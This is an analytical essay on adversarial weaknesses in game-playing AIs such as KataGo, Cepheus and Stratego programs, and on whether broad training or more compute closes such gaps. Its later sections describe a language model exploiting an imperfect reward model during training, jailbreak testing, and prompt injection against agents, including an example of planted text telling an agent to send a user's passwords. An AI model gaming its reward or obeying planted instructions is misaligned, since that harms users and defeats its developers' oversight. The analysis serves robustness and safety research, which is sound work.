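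Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap and without exploiting a blind spot. Win-rate analysis like KataGo's valued the handicap at about 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he lost the first game after a mistake in one corner, then won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points. *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, also in International Business Times, describes how he used a long, well-known opening sequence in the second game to settle about a quarter of the board early. In the third, he concentrated on territory. Shin told The Korea Times that he still couldn't say he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

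A claim from August 2026 is more relevant but much harder to assess. Ke Jie, a former world champion whom AlphaGo beat in 2017, reportedly said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to play stupidly. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's post on a Chinese news portal, quotes him as saying that messy moves lead the program along until it collapses, and that this works even after giving it nine stones. 网易's *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！* (2026) reported the remark a day earlier.

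The item on the portal gives no game records and doesn't identify the program's version. It also says researchers used a weak program to beat a strong one and humans then copied the method, which closely matches the attack on KataGo and Pelrine's win after giving it nine stones. So Ke may have been describing the old results rather than a new success against a repaired program.

Testing the new networks should not take an especially large amount of compute. Researchers could start with the existing adversaries and, if those fail, train them further, as they did in 2024, when 293 GPU-days were enough. The transformers may need more compute to run, and an adversary fitted to the older networks may take longer to adapt. A failure after 293 GPU-days would be only weak evidence that the problem is fixed, but a success would show that rings remain a problem after nearly four years of repairs.

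## Whether any bounded agent can be made nearly unexploitable

The poker program Cepheus is nearly safe against all opponents, which suggests that not every bounded agent has gaps a much weaker player could use. It plays heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that even a perfect opponent would beat Cepheus by an average of only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths per hand.

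The team calls a game essentially solved if a lifetime of play could not reveal a flaw. They imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, which gives a threshold of

$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.001 \text{ big blinds per hand}$$

Below this threshold, the perfect opponent would still have at least a one-in-twenty chance of failing to come out ahead after all those hands.

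Cepheus is clearly a bounded agent. Limit hold'em has about 1.4 × 10^13 decision points after merging equivalent ones, and the computation used 10.9 terabytes of disk, or roughly 6 bits per decision point. No Go network has room for even one bit per Go position.

Checkers is another counterexample. Schaeffer and colleagues solved it in 2007, so a program can now guarantee at least a draw from the opening position. Such a solution must account for every move the opponent might make but needs only one good move of its own in reply, so it doesn't have to cover every position.

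### How Cepheus learned

Cepheus also learned by self-play, so self-play does not have to leave large gaps. It used a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which two players play each other repeatedly. After each round, each player calculates how much better every action would have done than its actual play. The running total of these differences is its regret for that action, and in the next round it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets.

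Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have scored one point more and scissors two points more, so in the next round the player chooses paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds of the time.

If both players' average regret shrinks to zero, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Let *u(x, y)* be the first player's winnings when the players use strategies *x* and *y*, let *x̄* and *ȳ* be their average strategies over *T* rounds, and let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be their total regrets against the best fixed strategy. Then

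$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) - \min_y u(\bar x, y) = \frac{R_1 + R_2}{T}$$

The first player's average regret is the most it could have won against *ȳ*, minus what it actually won. The second player's is what it lost, minus the least it could have lost against *x̄*. Adding the two cancels the actual result and leaves the sum of the exploitabilities of *x̄* and *ȳ*.

Regret grows slowly in the variant behind Cepheus, which resets any negative running total of regret to zero. Suppose a decision has *A* actions whose values never differ by more than *L*. Because the player chooses actions in proportion to their totals, the changes in those totals cancel when weighted by the totals. The sum of the squared totals therefore rises by at most *AL*² per round, and after *T* rounds no total can exceed *L*√(*AT*). Dividing by *T* gives an average regret of at most *L*√(*A*/*T*), so quadrupling the number of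 rounds halves the bound.

A poker hand involves a series of decisions, and CFR applies this rule to each one separately. It weights each decision by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there, ignoring how likely the player's own choices are to do so. The player therefore keeps learning how to continue after moves it currently avoids. Any better strategy for the whole game consists of changes at individual decisions, so the total regret can't exceed the sum of the positive regrets at those decisions.

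KataGo's training has no equivalent of this bound. Each of the 1,579 rounds of Cepheus's training covered the whole game, and each decision had its own entry in a table, so improving one entry could not make another worse. KataGo visits a tiny fraction of Go positions during training, and every adjustment to its network affects how it evaluates many other positions.

The theorem is about average strategies, but Cepheus plays its latest strategy, which turned out to be less exploitable than the average. Bowling and colleagues had no proof that it would be, but they measured its exploitability by calculating its worst-case loss over the entire game.

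### Strong poker programs that lose more than folding would

Before Cepheus, programs for limit hold'em solved a simplified game, or abstraction, that treats similar hands as identical. Bowling and colleagues compared several of these programs with Cepheus. The losses below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to a perfect opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
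| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 9.2 | 37.1 |
| Cepheus | – | 0.986 |

The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than its predecessor did, but it was much more exploitable. Cepheus plays almost perfectly but doesn't target its opponent's particular weaknesses. A program can therefore do well against an excellent opponent and still have a serious weakness, as KataGo did.

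The gaps were far larger in no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any number of their chips and the game can have over 10^160 decision points. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested leading programs against a simple search called local best response. The search starts by treating every pair of hidden cards the program could hold as equally likely. After each action by the program, it updates these probabilities based on how often the program would take that action with each pair. It then picks the bet with the highest expected value, assuming that nobody will bet again.

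For example, suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the search considers betting 10 more. If the program would fold 40% of the time, and the search would win 30% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times (0.3 \times 20 - 0.7 \times 10) = 3.4 \text{ chips}$$

This way of playing is crude because it looks only one action ahead. Yet it won at least 3.18 big blinds per hand from every competition program tested, more than four times what those programs would have lost by always folding. In the 2016 competition, the top three programs finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another.

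Unlike an ordinary weak player, the search has access to the program's strategy for every hand. The adversary that beat KataGo had similar access to its victim's network. The figures don't apply to Libratus and DeepStack, which beat professionals soon after these tests, because those programs recompute their strategy during play.

Lisý and Bowling also traced where the losses came from. The table shows how much the search won when it bet only in the last two rounds, first with a few standard betting options and then with 56.

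| Program | Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything | 56 betting options |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program with no card abstraction | −536 | 2,403 |

The first four programs lost heavily even to bets that their abstractions nearly always included, so most of the loss came from treating different hands as the same. The last program distinguished every hand but had prepared only for the standard bets. A full best response limited to those bets would have won just 90 thousandths, and the cruder search lost to the program. When the search used other bet sizes, the program had to treat each one as the nearest standard bet, and it lost 2,403.

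The search's results show that a test can easily miss a weakness. When the search used all 56 options from the first round onward, it won only 619 from Hyperborean 2013 because it bet too early. When it was forced to wait before betting, it won 5,062.

### Neural networks in games small enough to check

Neural networks also have to generalise, but researchers rarely know how exploitable these networks are. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* reports exact measurements of exploitability in five games with 6 to 27 million decision points each. The games include versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex, played on a small board, in which players can't see each other's moves. The researchers compared seven deep-learning methods in 7,000 training runs.

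The best results came from fairly ordinary self-play that limited how far the policy moved in each update and rewarded it for keeping its choices random. The best settings gave randomness at least five times as much weight as standard software does. This stops the policy from cycling through strategies as it adapts to its latest opponent. It probably also exposes the agent to more of the game, because the agent keeps trying moves it would otherwise drop.

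Methods designed to approach an equilibrium did no better. PSRO, the pool-building method that Tseng and colleagues suggest for Go, did very badly. In each of the four board games, about nine in ten settings left its exploitability above 0.72, where 1 means the best opponent always wins. But the researchers tested only the original version of PSRO and stopped every run after 10 million steps. The result makes a quick success in Go less likely, but it doesn't show that PSRO would fail there.

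Even the better methods were far from perfect. In a check of the researchers' code, one reached an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in a version of hidden Hex. Without draws, the best opponent would win about 57% and 60% of games. A table-based version of CFR reached about 0.0004 and 0.001 on the same games. The paper gives two definitions of exploitability that differ by a factor of two, but the table-based version was at least about a hundred times less exploitable under either one.

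Limited coverage may explain part of this difference. The Hex variant has 27 million decision points, so a run of 10 million steps can visit at most 37% of them, while CFR visits all of them on every pass. The networks were still improving when training stopped. Their weaknesses were also much milder than KataGo's, which made it lose nearly every game.

### Training against a population

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested whether a wider range of opponents makes an agent harder to attack. Agents trained for 25 million steps, either by self-play or against a population whose members trained alongside them. These members differed only in their random starting weights, so nothing directly pushed them towards different strategies.

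In Laser Tag, where two players on a grid try to hit each other with light beams, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outperform a defender trained by self-play. Training the defender against 80 opponents nearly doubled the steps the attacker needed. But it also multiplied the defender's total training by 81, since each opponent trained for as long as the defender. The attacker's training fell from roughly 60% of the defender's total to between 1% and 3%.

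Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, whereas attackers facing self-play agents got worse with further training. Czempin and Gleave suspect that attacks on self-play agents are less stable, so population training may have only delayed successful attacks without making the agents safer.

The results were better in Simple Push, where one player must work out from the other's movements which of two landmarks is the real target. Two opponents were enough to make the agent much more robust, and adding more made no clear difference. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many distinct strategies a game has. Go presumably has a great many, given how many kinds of ring there are.

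The original version of Simple Push resisted attack even without a population. To find a successful attack, the researchers had to let the players send each other symbols that had no effect on movement or scoring. Attacks succeeded when there were 50 or more possible symbols but failed with fewer than 25. The extra symbols made the game no harder to play well, since a perfect player would ignore them, but they gave the agent many more inputs on which its training might have left it playing badly. This is some of the best evidence that gaps come from having to generalise.

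### Stratego and other games with hidden information

Researchers have since built very strong self-play programs for games far too large to check. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's program DeepNash, which learns in a game with rewards altered to penalise moving away from a reference policy. Once learning settles, the resulting policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. An idealised form of this process provably leads to a Nash equilibrium.

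The proof doesn't cover a neural network that has seen only a tiny fraction of the game. Perolat and colleagues found that the network's policy still gave a small probability to clear mistakes, and they added separate steps to filter these out. They could not train DeepNash directly against its best response, because computing one is intractable in Stratego. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) trains policies this way and proves convergence, but tests the method on only four small games.

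DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people and reached third place on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. DeepMind (2022) cited this ranking as evidence that DeepNash is "very hard for an opponent to exploit". But KataGo would also have ranked above every human player before anyone discovered the cyclic attack.

A later Stratego program, Ataraxos, faced a more demanding test. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 games it played over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, whom the paper calls the most decorated Stratego player ever. He was told that the program would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and was paid extra for wins and draws. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. At the 2025 world championship, visitors won two of 40 games against the program.

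A top player's failure to find a weakness in 20 games is some evidence that a program is hard to exploit, but the main evidence for both Stratego programs comes from games against people and, for DeepNash, older programs. Neither program's case rests on tests against an adversary trained specifically to beat it. Nor does the case for the program in Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, which topped all ten weekly rankings of an online strategy game and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. All three programs could have only small weaknesses, but they could also have large ones that nobody has searched for properly.

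### Resisting every efficient opponent in the long run

Cepheus is nearly unexploitable because its creators could check the whole game. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues study a reasoner that can never check everything, because it assigns probabilities to infinitely many mathematical statements. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement, and traders can buy shares that pay 1 if the statement turns out to be true. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

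The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, explains that "efficiently computable" can mean that the trader's computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Suppose the reasoner's price for a statement kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever. A trader who never holds more than one share could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 0.2 each time while risking little. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore settle on a price for each statement.

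Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable reasoner can meet this criterion. Their construction adds traders to a list one at a time and gives each a limited budget. Each day it sets prices at which the listed traders together can gain almost nothing.

This shows that an agent can have limits without being endlessly exploitable by opponents that also have limits. However, the reasoner uses far more computing time than the traders it resists. KataGo had a similar advantage, since it used much more training compute than its attackers, and it still lost. But KataGo was frozen during the attack, so an opponent could exploit the same mistake in every game, whereas the reasoner keeps changing its prices.

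The guarantee also offers very little protection on any particular day. A trader can make an enormous profit without this counting as exploitation, as long as its gains eventually stop growing. We could replace the reasoner's prices for the first million days with nonsense and it would still meet the criterion, because a finite number of days can add only a finite amount to any trader's gains. But in a Go match or a real attack, the first loss may be the one that matters.

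### Where to expect gaps

Not every bounded agent has serious gaps, therefore, but we should expect gaps where an agent must generalise beyond what it has checked. An agent can check positions it has never seen, by proof or by search. The proof of the rule for winning at Nim covers games nobody has played, and a search that reaches the end of a game can determine who wins from a new position. KataGo has neither a proof nor a search to the end of the game for most of the positions an adversary can reach.

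The poker program with no card abstraction illustrates the claim most clearly, because the same strategy was nearly safe against the bets it had prepared for and lost heavily to others. But the claim doesn't determine how large a gap will be. A perfect opponent would win only about a third as much from CFR-BR as from Hyperborean 2011, although both used the same simplified version of limit hold'em. CFR-BR's creators chose the strategy that loses least in the full game, whereas Hyperborean's creators solved the simplified game and hoped the solution would carry over.

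## Whether agents trained on broad data have similar gaps

A Go network that has never played itself should not have the ring weakness if self-play causes it, but could easily have it if the weakness comes from having to generalise. The best evidence comes from the network mentioned earlier, a convolutional-transformer hybrid that learned by imitating recorded games.

### Go networks trained on human games

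In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong amateurs and professionals, ranked 7 to 9 dan on the Go server Tygem. Each network had ten blocks of layers. One was purely convolutional. In the other (the hybrid), three of the ten were transformer blocks, which let each point on the board take in information directly from every other point.

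Tseng and colleagues describe the training data for this project and a similar one together, as games generated by convolutional programs and by humans, so it is unclear from their description whether self-play games were included. Ju and colleagues report that they trained their networks by self-play for 9-by-9 Go and the board game Hex, but used only human games for 19-by-19 Go to save compute.

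In the test on rings, each network played the adversary 30 times from each starting position, with the ring already on the board. The positions came from 24 games between the original cyclic adversary and KataGo.

| Test | Convolutional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against four early KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Games lost to the adversary from ring positions | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Average squared error in judging who owns the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
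| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

A network trained without self-play lost most of its games to an opponent that plays like a beginner. General weakness can't explain these losses, because the same network won slightly more than half its games against early versions of KataGo.

Each network also predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. A fully confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0, which favours neither player, has an error of 1. The convolutional network did much worse than if it had predicted 0 for every point. In 20 of the 24 games, its error was above 1. The hybrid did about as well on average as it would have by always predicting 0.

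Judging a ring correctly at the end of a game is also easier than saving it. The convolutional network judged the final positions of three games almost perfectly, but it still lost between 67% and 93% of the games that started from what appear to be the openings of those three games.

### What the human games leave out

Someone who blames self-play can reply that human games are narrow too. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* notes that such positions rarely occur in human games. If Wu's estimate for ordinary games applies, fewer than 1,000 of the million games contained a large ring that wasn't safe for some other reason.

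This reply is a substantial concession. It keeps the claim that agents neglect rare positions but drops the claim that self-play is necessary for this.

Human games should also provide accurate training data about rings, though few games contain one. In self-play, both sides judge the ring safe, so neither attacks it and the result seems to confirm their judgement. A 7-dan player knows how to capture a ring and how to save one, so the result of a human game reflects how safe the ring was. If false confirmation were the main problem, a network trained on human games should do much better than one trained by self-play. The convolutional network's 70% loss rate suggests that rarity alone can produce a serious weakness.

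But Ju and colleagues did not train the same ten-block networks by self-play on the full board, so we don't know whether self-play would have made them worse. They suggest that it might improve the hybrid. Tseng and colleagues' self-play transformer lost most of its games to an adversary trained against it. That gives little reason to expect an improvement, but the transformer differed from the hybrid in many other ways.

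A fair comparison would train each kind of network once on human games and once on self-play games, with rings equally common in both sets. If the networks trained by self-play still lost more often, self-play would be doing some harm beyond making rings rare. The existing result shows that the ring weakness can arise without self-play, but self-play may still have contributed to KataGo's.

### The same games and a different network

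The hybrid lost less often than the convolutional network from each of the 24 positions, which is very unlikely to be luck. Both networks learned from the same games, so the difference must come from the networks. This supports the view that a network's structure affects which rule it learns, and fits Wu's suspicion that passing information from point to point makes rings hard to judge.

The ladder results support the same conclusion. Ladders are common in human games, and Ju and colleagues collected more than 1.6 million of them from Tygem. They froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict from its internal values whether the player running away in a ladder would escape. Half of the ladders led to an escape, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The convolutional network scored only 59.2%, even though its training games must have contained many ladders.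 However, answers that were not confident enough counted as wrong, and the network had learned to predict moves and results, not whether ladders would lead to an escape.

The hybrid's loss rate of 23.9% probably understates its vulnerability, because the adversary trained against KataGo and was never retrained against the hybrid. An experienced Go player who studied the adversary's games observed that it memorises sequences that work on its victim. Even after reaching a winning position, it often makes mistakes that lose the advantage, because it has learned that KataGo won't punish them. Another program may punish these mistakes by accident, without detecting the threat to its ring.

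The hybrid also lost at least one game from 23 of the 24 positions. From the worst position, it lost half its games to an opponent that had never trained against it. An adversary that did train against it would only need to find a reliable way of reaching the worst few positions.

### KataGo's imitation of human players

KataGo's developers have a network that would make a better test. *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, the notes for a July 2024 release, introduces a network trained on many human games to predict what players of different ranks would do, rather than to find the best move. When set to imitate a 20-kyu player, who is close to a beginner, it predicts a reply near the opponent's last move. At 9 dan, it can find a precise weak point in the opponent's shape.

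Researchers could give a network trained on human games positions from the cyclic attack and have it predict a 9-dan player's move. Such a player would save the ring, so the network should predict one of the saving moves. If it didn't, it would have failed to learn something that the players in its training games knew. Nobody seems to have published this test.

The test would have to use the human-trained network alone. KataGo's release notes for version 1.15.3 describe one way of playing in a human style as "possibly mildly-superhuman", but it combines the human-trained network with a search that also relies on KataGo's ordinary network. If that combination lost a ring of stones, the ordinary network could be the cause.

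Human games may also carry some influence from self-play, because strong players have studied with Go programs since soon after AlphaGo. Ju and colleagues do not give the dates of their games. According to the forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, users can ask the human-trained network to imitate professionals from any year back to 1800, but that setting would not remove the influence, because the same network also learned from later games. Training a new network only on games from before 2016 would remove it. Doing so seems unlikely to make much difference, though, since people don't appear to have picked up KataGo's tendency to treat rings as safe.

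### Chess without self-play

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) describe a larger experiment, in chess, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. For every position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. It plays the move with the highest prediction, without searching.

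It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training. So unfamiliar positions are not a problem in themselves, just as they usually weren't for the simulated robots.

Against other programs, however, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the ratings of people and programs on Lichess may not be comparable. Another is that the transformer sometimes fails to finish off a won game. People rarely discover this because they tend to resign when they are losing badly, while programs keep playing.

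The cause of this failure is unusually clear. Stockfish scores positions in hundredths of a pawn, and Ruoss and colleagues convert a score *c* into a percentage chance of winning with

$$\frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

They then divide the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins. The top bin starts at about 99.2%, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 13 pawns. It also holds every larger lead and every forced checkmate, however many moves the checkmate takes. The transformer's ratings therefore give it little basis for choosing a checkmate in three moves over one in five. It also carries no plan over from the previous move, so it can switch between winning plans until the game is drawn or even lost. To prevent this, the researchers use Stockfish to choose the move when the transformer rates its top five moves above 99%.

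More games of the same kind would not fix the problem, because the labels leave out information the transformer needs. The problem also has little to do with rings. The transformer learned its labels well, whereas KataGo misjudged a type of position even though its labels were the right ones for a player trying to win.

A chess master who looked at the transformer's games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which could be closer to a blind spot. Ruoss and colleagues' main experiments do not include an adversary trained to cause such mistakes. They acknowledge that opponents might find weaknesses through repeated play, because the transformer always makes the same move in the same position. They slightly randomized its choices during the first five moves, partly to stop people from replaying a winning game.

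*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a similar transformer, trained with Stockfish 17, that is meant to find moves in any position. Tests on unusual positions are more demanding than tests on ordinary ones, but much less demanding than an attack, because an adversary keeps searching until it finds a position where the network fails.

It is also hard to be sure that self-play had no influence on networks like these. Ruoss and colleagues explain that Stockfish's evaluation network learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that relied on human chess heuristics, but chess developers often reuse one another's data. Self-play clearly influenced two other networks that Ju and colleagues mention. Sagri and colleagues trained a Go network on KataGo's self-play games, and Monroe and Chalmers trained a chess network on self-play games. Neither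 network learned by playing itself, but each could have blind spots for positions missing from those games. If the Go network misjudged rings, that would be almost no evidence about whether self-play was the cause.

### Image classifiers

Image classifiers learn from labelled photographs and have no opponent in training, yet tiny changes to an image can fool them. So serious gaps can arise without self-play, though there is some reason to think that the gaps in image classifiers have a cause that is absent in Go.

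Tseng and colleagues point out that in Go, playing well on average does not fundamentally conflict with playing well in the worst case, since perfect play achieves both. In image classification, the two goals can conflict. Suppose a classifier can rely on one of two features. The first gives the right label for 95% of ordinary images, but an attacker can change it at will and make the classifier wrong every time. The second gives the right label for only 80% of images, but an attacker cannot change it, so accuracy stays at 80% under attack. Training for average accuracy favours the first feature, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

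The failures of image classifiers show that self-play is not the only cause of gaps. But they are poor evidence about why KataGo misjudges rings, because KataGo gains nothing from that error, except perhaps some spare capacity for other positions.

Evidence from image classifiers is also mixed on whether a different architecture would help. Tseng and colleagues summarise some studies that found transformers modestly more robust than convolutional networks to altered images, and others that dispute this. In some studies, transformers were easier to fool when the attacker changed only a small patch of the image. This suggests that a new architecture can replace one weakness with another.

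### People

People are also not trained by self-play. They have much broader experience than a Go program and can learn from explanations as well as examples.

In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues reported that subtle adversarial changes to images, which influence machine perception, also influence human perception. But the effect on people may be small. If, for example, an altered image raised the share of people choosing one of two labels from 50% to 55%, the effect would be real, but nineteen out of twenty people would still answer as before. The cyclic adversary, by contrast, won 97.3% of its games against a program that should have won almost all of them. Nobody has shown that people have a weakness of that size at something they are very good at.

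Go players are a closer comparison. They see about as few rings as the networks that Ju and colleagues trained on human games, because those are the same games, but the players handle rings easily. This ability must therefore depend on how people learn, not just on which games they see. Perhaps a person who knows how capturing works can count a ring's liberties directly instead of inferring from past results whether rings tend to survive.

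Tseng and colleagues found that none of their defended programs was as robust as a human, but part of this result follows from how they define robustness. They call an agent human-robust if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. Mistakes that people also make don't count, so people could hardly fail by this standard, even if they had many weaknesses in common. The result therefore doesn't show that people have no blind spots.

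This definition is sensible for deciding whether a program can safely replace a person, because it identifies the new weaknesses the program would bring. It is less useful for deciding whether every bounded agent has gaps. To answer that question, researchers would need to search for human weaknesses as hard as they searched for KataGo's.

The novice Tony Wang's win over the cyclic adversary, described in *Human games*, is also weak evidence that humans lack such gaps, because that adversary had trained to beat KataGo. His win shows that he doesn't share KataGo's weakness, but he could still have others.

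### Language models

Language models learn from far more varied data than any Go program, but Tseng and colleagues list them with Go programs and image classifiers as systems that "fail catastrophically" on adversarial inputs. For language models, they cite HarmBench, a 2024 framework for testing whether models keep refusing harmful requests when someone tries to make them comply.

But a model with broad training may have had rather narrow training in the behaviour under attack. A language model first learns to predict a huge range of text, and its developers later teach it to refuse certain requests, using much less data. If an attacker gets past the refusals, a supporter of the coverage argument can say that the refusal training was too narrow. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the prediction that broad training removes gaps very hard to test, since any failure can count as evidence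 that some part of the training wasn't broad enough.

Training on broad data doesn't guarantee competence in every area, either. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an early general language model from OpenAI, on their chess puzzles. It solved 66.5% of them, compared with 95.4% for the chess transformer, which was trained on much narrower data that included far more chess. Newer language models are much more capable, but the comparison illustrates why the total amount of data is a poor guide to coverage.

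### Exploiting a model of human preferences

The closest parallel to the attack on KataGo is how developers train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Like KataGo under attack, the reward model works well on ordinary inputs, but another network trains against it and is rewarded for exploiting its mistakes.

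Gleave argued in the online discussion of the KataGo attack that language models of the time would learn to exploit the reward model unless something restrained them. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. If *p(y)* is the original probability of an answer *y*, *r(y)* is its score, and *β* is the strength of the penalty, then the policy that does best overall gives each answer a probability proportional to

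$$p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward model gives ordinary answers a score of 0 but wrongly gives 10 to a strange answer that the original model produces one time in a million. With *β* = 1, the formula multiplies the strange answer's weight by about 22,000, so the trained model gives it about 2% of the time. With *β* = 0.5, the factor is about 485 million, and the trained model gives it 99.8% of the time.

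A reward model that misjudges only one answer in a million can therefore misjudge nearly every answer it receives once another network trains against it. As with rings, the error rarely matters until an opponent has a reason to cause it. In this example, the failure requires only a rare error and an optimiser that benefits from it, and does not depend on self-play or a general shortage of broad data.

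In practice, developers can collect new comparisons once the language model starts giving strange answers, and people will rate those answers poorly. Another participant thought this makes the method very tolerant of faults, so an exploitable reward model mainly means that developers need more human feedback. Gleave largely agreed for this simple case. He said that, at worst, the language model would move from one exploit to the next without stabilizing, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He thought collecting the extra feedback could still be a serious burden.

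This resembles the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, except that a person can often tell that a strange answer is bad, whatever form it takes, while KataGo had to learn about each new ring from the results of games.

### Instructions from the wrong source

Developers increasingly deploy language models as agents that read web pages, emails and files and then act for a user. An attacker can plant instructions in that material that the agent may follow. This resembles the Go attack in that the attacker needs little skill compared with what the agent can do.

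The usual measure of this weakness is the share of attempts that succeed, which is easy to misread. If each attempt has an independent chance *a* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-a)^k$$

At a success rate of 1%, far below the cyclic adversary's 97.3%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Many attackers can make that many attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, since an agent that resists a message once will probably resist it again, so an attacker who varies the attempts has a better chance than one who repeats them.

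Test results also depend on whether the attacks were designed for the agent being tested. KataGo's February 2024 repair almost stopped the previous cyclic attack, but a new cyclic attack then won most of its games against the repaired agent. Testing only the old attack would have made the weakness seem nearly gone. A low attack success rate against a deployed agent is good evidence of safety only if skilled attackers had time to adapt to that agent's defences.

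Even a high rate would not show that the agent has the same kind of gap as KataGo. KataGo misjudges whether a ring is about to be captured, which depends only on the position and the rules. An agent deciding whether to follow an instruction has to consider who wrote it and what the user wants, so it might understand a planted instruction fully and still be wrong about whether the instruction has any authority. For example, if a user asks an agent to assemble an order by following the steps in a supplier's document, it should follow those steps but ignore a line in the same document telling it to send the user's passwords to a stranger.

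However, a faulty rule may cause both failures. In most of the text a model learns from, an instruction that seems addressed to the reader comes from someone entitled to give it. A model could therefore learn to respond to an instruction's wording instead of checking its source. The two rules would agree in nearly every ordinary case, much as Wu's two ways of counting liberties do, and would give different results only when an attacker arranged it.

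Researchers could test this by keeping an instruction's wording the same and changing only its source. If the agent's behaviour hardly changed, it would be relying on the wording. They could then train it on examples from some sources and test it on others. An agent that had learned to check the source should resist planted instructions in kinds of documents not seen in training, whereas one that had memorised exceptions would have to learn each kind separately, as KataGo seems to have done with rings.

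## Whether more compute closes the gaps

If KataGo misjudges rings because its memory and computing time are limited, more of either should help. An agent can compute for longer before each decision, or its developers can give it a larger network. People who blame self-play or a faulty rule also expect some improvement, because a deeper search should catch some of the network's mistakes. The views differ more on how quickly the gaps should shrink and on whether attackers can keep up using less compute.

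### KataGo at ten million visits

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary against the original, unpatched KataGo at widely different levels of search. The log-odds in the last column are the natural logarithm of the adversary's wins divided by its losses, so zero means equal wins and losses.

| Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% confidence interval | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
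| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% | 3.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 69–91% | 1.52 |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 58–84% | 0.94 |

Win rates bunch together near 100%, so a steady trend is easier to see in the log-odds. For each tenfold increase in search, they fall by about

$$\frac{3.58 - 0.94}{\log_{10} 10{,}000{,}000 - \log_{10} 4{,}096} \approx 0.78$$

At that rate, removing the remaining 0.94 would take about 16 times as many visits, or about 160 million per move. KataGo would then win only half its games against an opponent that a novice can beat. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so a game in which KataGo made 100 moves at 160 million visits each would last more than two months.

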